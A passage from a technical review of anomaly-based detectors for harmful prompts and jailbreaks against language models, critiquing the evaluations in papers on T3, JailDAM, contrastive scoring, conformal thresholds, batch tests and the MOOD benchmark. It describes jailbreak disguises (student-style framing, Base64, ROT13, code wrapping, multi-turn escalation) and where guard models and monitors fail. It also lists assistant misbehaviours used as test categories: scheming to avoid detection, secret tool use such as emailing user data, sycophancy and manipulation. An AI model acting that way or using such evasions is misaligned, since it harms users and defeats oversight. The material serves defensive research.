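T3 is clearly better on AdvBench, but PolyGuard beats both versions of T3 on four of the six collections. Another guard model, DuoGuard, does better still on BeaverTails (0.853) and XSTest (0.842). Neither version of T3 is consistently better, and they differ by 0.12 on BeaverTails. A developer without attack examples would have no good way to choose between the two versions.

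The paper also reports FPR@95, which it defines in the usual way, as a share of the safe prompts, but the published numbers don't fit that definition. In one small test with 46 attacks and 250 harmless prompts, the reported rate was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 and doesn't match any whole number out of 250. In another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, several failed detectors have an F1 of 0.8333, which is what a detector scores if it labels every prompt safe and safe prompts are the positive class.

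The figures therefore seem to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold lets 95% of safe prompts through. This is also useful, since it shows how many attacks are caught at a false positive rate of 5%. If so, the mixture version catches 84% of AdvBench, 46% of JailbreakBench, 41% of MaliciousInstruct, 33% of HarmBench, 22% of BeaverTails and 19% of XSTest. The claim by Ganguly and colleagues that T3 reduces false positive rates by up to 40 times would then be about missed harmful text.

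The same measure shows how much T3 relies on the test batch. In an ablation, the researchers removed features and tested again on toxic text. With only precision and density, which score each prompt separately, T3 missed between 21% and 35% of the toxic texts in four collections. With only recall and coverage, it missed at most 4%. Most of T3's advantage therefore comes from the features that compare a prompt with other test prompts, and in these tests there were many other prompts from the same toxic collection. (The typicality test on images also worked far better on batches.)

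It isn't clear whether Ganguly and colleagues scored harmless and harmful prompts in one batch or separately. An ICICLE tutorial for an image version of the method puts normal and anomalous test images in separate lists, but doesn't show how the program scores them. Either way, a real attacker's prompt might be the only one of its kind that day.

T3's results also depend on the encoder, and on toxic text they got worse with larger encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On RealToxicityPrompts, the AUROC of the mixture version fell from 0.928 to 0.696 with the 4-billion-parameter encoder and 0.711 with the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer would need labelled toxic text to discover this drop, and without it might reasonably expect a larger encoder to help.

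### Scores below chance

Older anomaly scores did much worse on the same collections. Ganguly and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance directly to text vectors, again fitting them only on harmless data.

| Collection | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Nearest neighbour, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.425 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.672 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.379 |
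| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.560 |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.221 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.450 |

On AdvBench, the harmful request is closer than the harmless prompt to the centre of the reference set in 73% of pairs. This is probably because AdvBench's commands are short and similar, with few features that would move them away from the average, while the harmless prompts vary much more.

High dimensions make this worse, because hardly any normal data lie near the centre. If a vector has 1,024 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its distance from the centre averages about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Ganguly and colleagues found that 10,000 Alpaca prompts fit this pattern closely. A detector that flags only large distances would score a prompt at a distance of 30 as extremely normal, even though it is almost three standard deviations closer to the centre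 than average.

Flipping the direction of the Mahalanobis score would help on AdvBench but not in general. On six collections of toxic comments, the unflipped score has an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.73, so flipping it would lower all six to below 0.5. A two-sided threshold, as in the typicality test, could flag both kinds of text, but only if their scores fall outside the range for ordinary harmless prompts.

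The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume one central cloud, but it still does badly on four of the six collections. This suggests that the single-cloud assumption isn't the only problem. Many of the harmful requests must have close neighbours in the reference set. Some are probably harmless instructions with a similar length and grammar. Others may be harmful questions if the reference set included hh-rlhf, which has conversations in which people ask an assistant for harmful things.

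T3 may avoid the problem on AdvBench because AdvBench requests are so similar to one another. Each request's nearest test neighbours are other AdvBench requests, so its ball is small and contains few reference prompts, as in the last row of the worked example. Precision and density alone might well have failed here, but there is no direct evidence because the ablation covered only toxic text and a multilingual safety collection.

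The variety of the harmless data also affects results on toxic text. In a demonstration with Alpaca as the only harmless source, Mahalanobis distance separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944, but with the broader mixture of sources it reached at most 0.73 on the toxic collections. A narrow reference set can inflate a detector's score because almost any text from another source looks anomalous by comparison.

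### Jailbreaks in the tests

Ganguly and colleagues say that T3 can detect new jailbreaks after training on safe data alone. But AdvBench, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct consist mainly of plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. XSTest pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that use similar words, to show whether a model refuses too often, so it isn't a set of jailbreaks either.

The JailbreakBench test may be an exception. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/293, so it seems to have used 293 prompts, but the benchmark has only 100 harmful requests. The rest may be jailbreak versions of those requests, though the paper doesn't describe them. T3 caught about half of this set at a false positive rate of 5%.

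The clearest test on fluent jailbreaks used 46 prompts from HILL, a method that rewrites a harmful request as a student's question. One begins "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 and missed 2 of the 46 at the same false positive rate. The prompts are meant to pass as ordinary educational questions, and a perplexity filter would probably miss them.

But the comparison was narrow. For this test, the researchers fitted T3 on 1,250 prompts from Dolly and used 250 other Dolly prompts as the harmless examples. All the jailbreaks came from one method and may share phrases such as "I am studying". A detector that reacted to that style would do just as well, but it would also flag real students. The test lacked a control set of harmless questions in the same style.

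WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, includes harmless prompts written to look like attacks, which could have served as a similar control. But Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, regardless of its label, so T3 scored better if it flagged harmless prompts that merely resemble jailbreaks. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.89 on the human-labelled part of the collection. The examples counted as harmless again came from the sources of the reference set instead of from WildGuardMix.

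### Harm or a different source?

T3 scored highest on tests where the harmful and harmless examples differed in much more than harm. With the SVM, its AUROC was 0.994 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. The harmless examples were instructions to an assistant, so a detector that flagged all tweets could also have done very well. The same applies to the tests on harmful prompts about code or human resources, where T3's AUROC was above 0.99. The researchers describe this as transfer to new domains, but the harmless examples were all general instructions from outside those domains.

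In another of their examples, the reference set consists of mathematical problems, and nearly every detector they tried can pick out questions about philosophy or cooking almost perfectly. They present this as a success, and it would be one for a mathematics tutor that should stay on topic. But in a general assistant the same ability causes false alarms, because the cooking questions are harmless.

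OR-Bench gives better evidence, because the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. Language models often refuse its safe prompts by mistake. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.911 with the mixture and 0.934 with the SVM, compared with 0.931 for DuoGuard. At a false positive rate of 5%, the mixture version caught 78% of the toxic prompts. Published figures imply that LlamaGuard, another guard model, caught 85% of the toxic prompts but flagged about 7% of the safe ones, so it is hard to rank against the mixture version.

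But the researchers refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts before testing it on 1,500 others, an advantage that doesn't appear in the headline claim. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept a difficult kind of harmless prompt from a few thousand examples, much as Feng and colleagues propose. It doesn't show that the detector fitted on 40,000 general instructions would accept them, which a reader would expect from a claim about reduced over-refusal.

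In a test on hh-rlhf, the harmless examples were responses that people had preferred, and the harmful ones were responses they had rejected in the same conversations. Neither T3 nor any other method did better than chance. The test was very hard because the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word, and a rejected response isn't necessarily harmful. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind work only when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions.

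The claim about languages has the same gap as the one about domains. The researchers fitted T3 on 30,000 OpenAssistant prompts and tested it on harmful prompts in 14 languages from RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text. With the SVM, the AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language, including English, so an unfamiliar language can't be the whole reason for the detections.

For each language, however, the test contained only harmful prompts, while the harmless examples came from OpenAssistant. A detector that flagged every prompt in Japanese would get an excellent result on the Japanese test. To show that T3 transfers to a language, the researchers would have needed harmless prompts in that language and a count of how many it flagged, as in the test on Swahili described in the section on combined detectors. (OpenAssistant's data are also multilingual, so unless the researchers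 filtered them, the reference set already contained some of the languages to which T3 was supposed to transfer.)

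## False alarms on unusual harmless prompts

An anomaly detector flags whatever differs from its reference set, harmful or not. In one test, JailDAM gave harmless questions about medical images slightly higher anomaly scores, on average, than jailbreaks. Training on labelled harmful examples can help a detector distinguish attacks from unusual harmless prompts, but it may then miss new kinds of attack. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of a service's million daily prompts are jailbreaks, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 real ones.

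### Unfamiliar or harmful?

A perplexity filter can flag harmless prompts as unusual, including prompts with a typing error, plainly worded requests in Finnish and ordinary AlpacaEval instructions.

Hidden states have the same problem, because they also reflect a prompt's subject, language and format. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this with two classifiers, each trained on labelled prompts to recognize harm from hidden states. The table gives each classifier's AUROC on two tasks.

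| Classifier reads | Harmful or harmless? | Which of two harmless collections? |
|---|---|---|
| An early layer | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| A middle layer | 0.933 | 0.792 |

The early-layer classifier is better at telling two harmless collections apart than at recognizing harm, so the paper calls it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer classifier is much better at recognizing harm, but its scores still differ clearly between the two harmless collections. Both classifiers were trained on labels that could have taught them to ignore topic. An anomaly detector has no such labels, so it treats a new topic like any other departure from the reference set.

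Feng and colleagues propose adding unusual harmless prompts to the reference set. T3's results on OR-Bench suggest that this reduces false alarms on the kinds of prompts a developer has already noticed. But users keep raising new subjects, and every addition widens the region in which an attack can pass as normal.

### A re-test with new harmless inputs

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* re-examines Nian and colleagues' test of JailDAM, in which all the harmless inputs came from the MM-Vet benchmark.

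The researchers first tried two simple detectors, one based on the distances to the three nearest neighbours and the other on Mahalanobis distance. They fitted both on 414 MM-Vet inputs, none of which were attacks, then tested them on the remaining fifth of the benchmark and on three collections of jailbreaks.

| Detector | Source of the vectors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Layer 16 of LLaVA, the protected model | 0.994 |
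| Nearest neighbour | Layer 16 of LLaVA | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis | FLAVA, a separate model | 0.977 |
| Nearest neighbour | FLAVA | 0.887 |
| JailDAM | CLIP, a separate model | 0.955 |

These near-perfect scores partly reflect an easy test. FLAVA's vectors contain no information about how LLaVA reacts to a prompt, yet Mahalanobis distance on them beats JailDAM. When the researchers plotted the vectors, the harmless and malicious inputs formed clearly separate clusters, but these overlapped substantially once the researchers added inputs from other collections.

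The small reference set probably contributes to these false alarms too. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and 414 inputs are too few to estimate the variance in most directions, so the detector uses an assumed value. If that value is small, any movement in those directions adds a lot to the distance. A new kind of picture could easily cause such movement, whether or not it was harmful.

For the harder test, the researchers used JailDAM instead of the two plain detectors. They trained it on MM-Vet as before and kept the same jailbreaks from MM-SafetyBench. They added two kinds of harmless input to the test that were not in its training data: questions about medical images and text-only instructions.

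| Harmless test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| MM-Vet, medical images and text instructions | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

False alarms rose from about 5 to about 76 for every 100 jailbreaks caught. Part of that increase comes from testing more harmless inputs. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the number of harmless inputs, also fell by 0.21.

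JailDAM's average reconstruction error was 0.099 for MM-Vet, 0.158 for the jailbreaks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so any threshold that flagged most of the jailbreaks would also flag many of the medical questions. The text instructions were also new to JailDAM but had low errors, probably because they are easier to reconstruct.

It isn't clear how much the performance of the two plain detectors would have dropped on this test. Using LLaVA's own hidden states might have helped, but these detectors, too, had learned what is normal from a single benchmark.

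### Comparing a prompt with harmful examples

The researchers' solution is to measure how close a prompt is to known harmful prompts as well as to harmless ones. Their Mahalanobis version computes

$$s(x) = \min_{d \in \text{harmless}} D_M(z, \mu_d, \Sigma_d) \;-\; \min_{d \in \text{harmful}} D_M(z, \mu_d, \Sigma_d)$$

Here $z$ is a shortened version of the prompt's hidden state. Each training collection $d$ has its own mean $\mu_d$ and covariance $\Sigma_d$, and $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance. A high score means the prompt is closer to a harmful collection than to any harmless one. A second version instead uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest harmful example.

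Some invented distances illustrate the difference:

| Prompt | To nearest harmless collection | To nearest harmful collection | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless question | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Harmless question on a new subject | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Jailbreak of a known kind | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Jailbreak of a new kind | 8 | 11 | −3 |

A detector that uses only the first distance can't separate the last three prompts. The contrastive score separates the harmless question from the known jailbreak, but it is the same for the harmless question and the new jailbreak.

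The method uses labels at every stage. The training data contain 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 malicious ones. The malicious ones are 300 plain harmful requests, 150 jailbreaks that people had shared online and 550 multimodal attacks of two kinds. The researchers also use labels to choose layers, to train a small network that shortens each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256, and to set the threshold. Choosing layers seems to need the least labelled data. With just 100 ordinary instructions and 100 plain harmful requests, the researchers ranked layers 17, 19 and 20 highest, close to the layers 14 to 16 they chose using carefully matched pairs.

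According to the paper, the score approximates the likelihood ratio between malicious and benign prompts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector based on the exact ratio would have the highest possible recall at any given false positive rate. But the approximation is rough, because for Gaussian data the ratio depends on the difference between squared distances, while the score uses the difference between the distances themselves. A prompt at distances 3 and 1 gets a score of 2, and one at distances 10 and 8.5 gets only 1.5. The differences between their squared distances are 8 and 27.75, which reverses the ranking.

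The main test used roughly equal numbers of harmless and malicious inputs, with the harmless ones drawn from three collections that were new to the detectors. The contrastive results are averages over 20 training runs at layer 16 of LLaVA.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, harmless data only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for harmful data | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
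| Contrastive, nearest neighbours | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

Harmful examples clearly improved the ranking of prompts, but the false positive rates were still high. At the other layers and on the two other models, the contrastive detectors flagged between 15.5% and 25.2% of harmless inputs on average. The threshold is a likely cause, since the researchers set it on held-out data from the training collections and then applied it to new collections. If harmless inputs score higher in the new collections than in the training collections, the threshold is too low for them.

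AUROC doesn't reveal this problem. When the researchers left out the shortening step on the InternVL3 model, the Mahalanobis version still had an AUROC of 0.81, but its accuracy was 50.6% and its F1 was 0.669, almost exactly what flagging every input in a balanced test would give.

The false positive rate also depends on random variation in training. For the nearest-neighbour version in the table, the rate had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between runs and was only 1.7% in the best run. A developer would need harmless prompts from the new sources to identify that run.

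To test how well the contrastive approach adapts to a different kind of attack, the researchers used multi-turn jailbreaks, in which each message looks harmless but the conversation gradually becomes malicious. The approach detected only 11.2% of them without examples. Five to ten examples improved detection dramatically, which helps once someone has noticed an attack, but anomaly detection is supposed to catch attacks before then.

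### The effect of rare attacks

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of which are jailbreaks. A detector with 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 70 jailbreaks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so about 0.7% of the prompts it flags are jailbreaks.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, recall is $r$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then

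$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For the same detector, precision depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Jailbreaks per million prompts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |

Better recall hardly helps in the first case, because catching all 100 jailbreaks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. For half the alarms to be real at 70% recall, the detector could flag no more than about one in 14,000 harmless prompts.

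This problem is hard to see in tests where half of the inputs are attacks. In such a test, about 86% of the contrastive Mahalanobis detector's alarms would be correct. If only 100 in a million prompts were jailbreaks, the detector would catch about 97 of them and flag about 152,000 harmless prompts at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

The researchers acknowledge that real traffic is mostly harmless and suggest choosing a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 1%. They expect recall to stay high because AUROC is close to 0.99, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at that threshold. A detector could score 2% of harmless prompts above every attack and the rest below every attack. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but at a 1% false positive rate it would catch no attacks. Unusual harmless prompts could easily produce a high-scoring group like this.

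The burden of a false alarm depends on what the system does with it. If a person took 30 seconds to review each of the 10,069 alarms in the first case, the reviews would take 84 hours a day. An automatic second check would be far less burdensome.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A quantile of harmless scores gives a threshold without attack examples. Conformal calibration is a slightly more careful version of the same idea, and it comes with a guarantee. The developer sets aside $n$ harmless prompts that played no part in fitting the detector and computes their scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new prompt with score $s$ then gets the p-value

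$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". The detector flags the prompt if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false positive rate that the developer will accept.

With 999 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 0.01$, the detector flags a prompt if no more than nine calibration prompts score at least as high. Suppose the new prompt is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration prompts. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the chance of a place in the top ten is 1%. (Ties can only lower the chance.)

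This argument requires the prompts to be exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. It doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, or even to be useful for detecting attacks. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the same guarantee, because the guarantee covers false alarms but not recall.

The 1% false positive rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration prompts, a particular detector's rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration prompts is $1/(n+1)$, so reaching one false alarm in 14,000 requires about 14,000 calibration prompts, and a stable threshold requires many more.

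Undetected attacks in the calibration set raise the threshold, so the detector misses more attacks. If the five highest of the 999 scores belong to attacks, the effective false positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

### When the traffic changes

The guarantee lapses when new prompts no longer resemble the calibration prompts. Suppose 5% of prompts are suddenly about a new subject, and 30% of those score above the threshold. If the false positive rate on everything else is still 1%, the overall rate becomes

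$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 2.45\%$$

At a million prompts a day, that is about 24,500 false alarms instead of 10,000, and 15,000 of them come from prompts about the new subject. Someone who sends ten such prompts a day would trigger three false alarms on average. Even when the overall rate is exactly 1%, false alarms can be concentrated among speakers of a rare language or members of one profession.

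One possible fix is to give more weight to the calibration prompts that resemble current traffic. If code made up 10% of the calibration set but is now half of the traffic, each code prompt should get a weight of 5 and every other prompt a weight of about 0.56. This works only for kinds of prompt that the calibration set already contains, so it can't help with Swahili prompts if the set has none.

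Estimating the weights is also hard. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this repair on four trained safety classifiers, taking the weights from a simple model trained to tell old prompts from new ones by their hidden states. For three of the classifiers, that model separated the two groups perfectly, which pushed every weight to the lowest permitted value, so the weighting had no effect. For one type of change, reducing the hidden states to 32 dimensions raised coverage, the share of prompts whose set of possible labels includes the right one, by 33 percentage points on one classifier and 20.5 on another. But Leong describes the method as a heuristic that often fails and has no guarantee.

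The developer can instead recalibrate on recent prompts. A new harmless subject then quickly counts as normal, but so does a wave of attacks that nobody has noticed.

### Testing many prompts together

A single unusual prompt is weak evidence of an attack, but a sudden increase in similar unusual prompts is stronger. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes a 2026 method that tests whether the hidden states of a batch of incoming prompts could have come from the same distribution as those of an attack-free reference set. The paper cites evidence that attackers who keep querying a model and adjusting their prompts can evade even the strongest defences that check one prompt at a time. These attackers send many related prompts, which may be easier to notice together.

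Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, explain how a general test of this kind works. It looks for a function $f(x)$ that is positive where the batch contains more points than the reference set predicts and negative where it contains fewer. If $f(x) = \log 2$, the batch has twice the expected density at $x$. The test statistic is

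$$t = 2 \max_f \left[\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} f(x) - \sum_{x \in \text{reference}} w\left(e^{f(x)} - 1\right)\right]$$

where $w$ adjusts for the different sizes of the two sets.

Suppose 1% of the reference prompts lie in some region of the hidden-state space, so a batch of 10,000 prompts should have about 100 there. Suppose the batch has 150 instead. Setting $f$ to $\log 1.5$ in that region and zero elsewhere gives $t = 2(150 \log 1.5 - 50)$, or about 21.6. The excess of 50 prompts is five standard deviations.

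The test picks the function $f$ with the largest $t$, so it will find some excess even in a batch without attacks. Grosso and colleagues therefore run the test on many artificial batches drawn from anomaly-free data and measure how often $t$ is at least as large as the observed value. A very flexible $f$ fits larger chance differences, which makes real ones harder to recognize, so their method allows $f$ only a small number of local bumps.

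Harmless traffic dilutes the signal. The simplest batch test just counts the flags from an ordinary detector. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ prompts in a batch are attacks, the expected excess of flags, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\,(r-f)}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

where $r$ is the detector's recall and $f$ is now its false positive rate. With 100 jailbreaks in a million prompts, 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate, this is only 0.7 standard deviations, which looks like ordinary variation. An excess of three standard deviations needs about 1,900 prompts if 1% are attacks, but about 19 million if 0.01% are. Making attacks 100 times rarer requires a batch 10,000 times larger.

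Grouping prompts by account can reduce the dilution. If one account sends 1,000 prompts and 100 of them are jailbreaks, the detector would flag about 79 instead of the expected 10, an excess of 22 standard deviations. A test can also look for attacks whose hidden states are close together. If all 100 jailbreaks in a million prompts fall in a region that normally holds 100 prompts, the count there doubles, an excess of ten standard deviations. The test would still have to find that region among many others, though.

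The 2026 test detected attacks in the llama3-jailbreaks collection significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also shows which hidden-state features caused an alarm, which gives an operator a starting point for finding the responsible prompts. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* reports that the jailbreaks formed two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one for direct requests and one for requests with added scaffolding.

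The same division appears in harmless data, so an increase in harmless prompts with elaborate framing might look much like an increase in jailbreaks with such framing.

The test needs only an attack-free reference set, so it can work without attack examples. The operator still has to choose a layer and a batch size, and could easily end up tuning both on known attacks. Batch testing also can't stop the first attacks in a batch unless the system holds back its answers until the test finishes.

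Harmless changes can also cause false alarms when a detector tests prompts in batches. If a news story raises the share of prompts on some subject from 1% to 1.1%, a batch of a million prompts will include 1,000 more of them than expected, or ten standard deviations. A larger batch makes the test more sensitive to attacks, but also to changes like this one. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes testing whether the new data are substantively worse than the reference data, as measured by outlier scores, instead of whether they differ at all. That should prevent many alarms when a familiar subject becomes more popular, but an unfamiliar harmless subject could still raise the outlier scores and trigger the test.

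Leong tested a simpler monitor that compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with its earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of simulated changes and, with the shorter window, needed about 40 prompts on average. But the new traffic in those simulations was mostly harmful, with few harmless prompts to dilute the signal. On varied production traffic, the false alarm rate was 5.4 times higher unless the monitor was first recalibrated on representative prompts.

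## Combining an anomaly score with a trained safety classifier

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, while an anomaly score measures how unfamiliar it is. Adding an anomaly score can help because a guard model may miss harmful conversations unlike those it was trained on. In a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, adding two anomaly scores to a guard model raised its recall on jailbreaks from 46% to 70%. But one of those scores made the system flag nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

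### Guard models on new attacks

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised 100 plain unsafe requests in three ways. LlamaGuard-8B flagged 72% of the original requests. Disguising the requests lowered this to 50% when a template cut each one into pieces for the model to rejoin, 20% when it was inside program code, and 12% when it was in Base64.

Every guard model that Young tested had lower accuracy on his new prompts than on published ones, but some of these falls are misleading. About 38% of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through gets a lower accuracy on the new set automatically. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, yet the published figures imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard-8B really did get worse. It caught about 90% of the published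 harmful prompts and roughly a third of the new ones. (The counts in the paper don't quite add up, so these shares are approximate.)

The hardest prompts in Young's test were disguised as corporate business, and the best model caught only 25% of them. An anomaly score might well miss them too, because they are written in ordinary professional English.

### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues combine the scores with a weighted sum:

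$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ compensates for the scores' very different scales. In the researchers' experiments, Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw outputs are much smaller. To use perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together, the researchers put both on a common scale, average them, and add the result to the guard score.

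Here are some invented scores with $\lambda = 0.1$. The guard model alone flags scores above 2, and the combined system flags scores above 8.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged by guard / combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | −4 | 60 | 2.0 | No / no |
| Familiar and harmful | 5 | 65 | 11.5 | Yes / yes |
| New jailbreak | 1 | 95 | 10.5 | No / yes |
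| Harmless, in a new language | −5 | 140 | 9.0 | No / yes |
| Harmful, in a very common format | 2.5 | 50 | 7.5 | Yes / no |

The last row shows a weakness of adding scores. Feng and colleagues want to flag a conversation if it looks unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a sum, a very low anomaly score can cancel a high guard score. A separate threshold for each score would avoid this, though the system would have to divide the allowed false alarms between them.

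The researchers give the anomaly score the largest weight $\lambda$ that doesn't lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false positive rate. This requires labelled unsafe conversations, but only of familiar kinds. The choice doesn't account for unfamiliar harmless conversations, so the resulting weight can cause many false alarms on them.

### The MOOD benchmark

Existing guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure because their developers have probably trained them on a huge range of safety data. Even if researchers found several failures that were new to today's models, developers would soon train the next models on them. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models and leaving certain known failures out of the training data. They published the resulting benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), in May 2026.

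The guard models are trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The user prompts come from hh-rlhf, and the responses come from a language model instructed to show a given level of harmful intent. Another model scored how harmful the responses actually were. The monitors take both the user's and the assistant's messages as input, so the benchmark covers attacks by users and bad behaviour by the model.

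| Held-out failure | Conversations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | The user disguises a harmful request |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | The assistant uses a nonexistent tool or hides an error |
| Hidden tool use | 1,488 | The assistant secretly takes an action, such as emailing user data |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes code with security flaws |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant plans harm and tries to avoid detection |
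| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant flatters the user instead of being truthful |
| Controlling | 1,499 | The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices |

The researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flags 1% (about 22) of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, then measure recall on each failure.

Feng and colleagues also used a language model to check samples of the training data for the held-out failures. It flagged 2.9% of the guard model's training conversations as matching the description of jailbreaks, and 7.8% as matching the description of controlling behaviour. They attribute most of these matches to errors by the checking model, but a few real examples may remain.

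### Results

The main results are for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Recall at a 1% FPR | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
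| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. For the seven held-out failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3% with the guard model to 39.2% with both anomaly scores.

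The gain is largest for jailbreaks. On all six models in the study, each of the three combinations caught more jailbreaks than the guard model alone. Adding both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised recall on jailbreaks from 12.4% to 35.9% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but only from 49.5% to 51.6% on Gemma 2 27B, where adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 62.4%. A developer without examples of new attacks would struggle to choose between the combinations.

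These figures are also weak evidence about fluent jailbreaks. The benchmark's definition of a jailbreak includes make-believe settings, encoded messages, and irrelevant text placed around a harmful question. One of the published examples uses ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Perplexity should help detect such text, and Feng and colleagues don't report separate results for readable and encoded jailbreaks.

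The gain from anomaly scores also depends heavily on the false positive rate. At 0.5%, average recall is 33.7% for the guard model alone and 35.5% with both scores added. At 2%, it is 44.1% for the guard model alone and 56.3% with Mahalanobis distance added. The table with these rates gives slightly different 1% figures from the main results, such as 44.8% with both scores instead of 45.7%. Anomaly scores raised recall least at the strictest threshold, and a service where attacks are rare needs an even stricter one. Letting the guard model alone flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% raised its recall almost as much as adding both anomaly scores at 1%.

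### How much depends on labels

The combined system learns from safety labels but not from examples of the held-out failures. The researchers fitted both anomaly detectors to safe conversations, and neither the threshold nor $\lambda$ depends on the held-out data.

But the Mahalanobis score depends more on labels than this suggests, because it uses the last token's hidden state in the guard model's final layer, and the guard model learned these states from safe and unsafe examples. The researchers also tried the original Gemma model, before any safety training, and two other ways of combining tokens.

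| Source of the hidden states | Mean over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

These are average recalls for the guard model with Mahalanobis distance added, compared with 38.8% without it. Using the original model's hidden states adds at most 1.2 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit comes from one of the six configurations, which relies on safety labels.

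Feng and colleagues compare configurations by recall on the test sets, so their choice may also have depended on the held-out failures. A developer who had only familiar unsafe conversations would have seen recalls between 90.8% and 91.3%. The chosen configuration was also the best by this measure, but it detected only one or two more of the 784 conversations than the next one. For new attacks, the system meets the first two of the three degrees of label-freedom, but it's doubtful whether it meets the third.

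The evidence that perplexity works without harmful examples is stronger. The model used to compute it was trained only on conversations labelled safe, and perplexity still raised recall on jailbreaks by 15 points.

### Failures that every score misses

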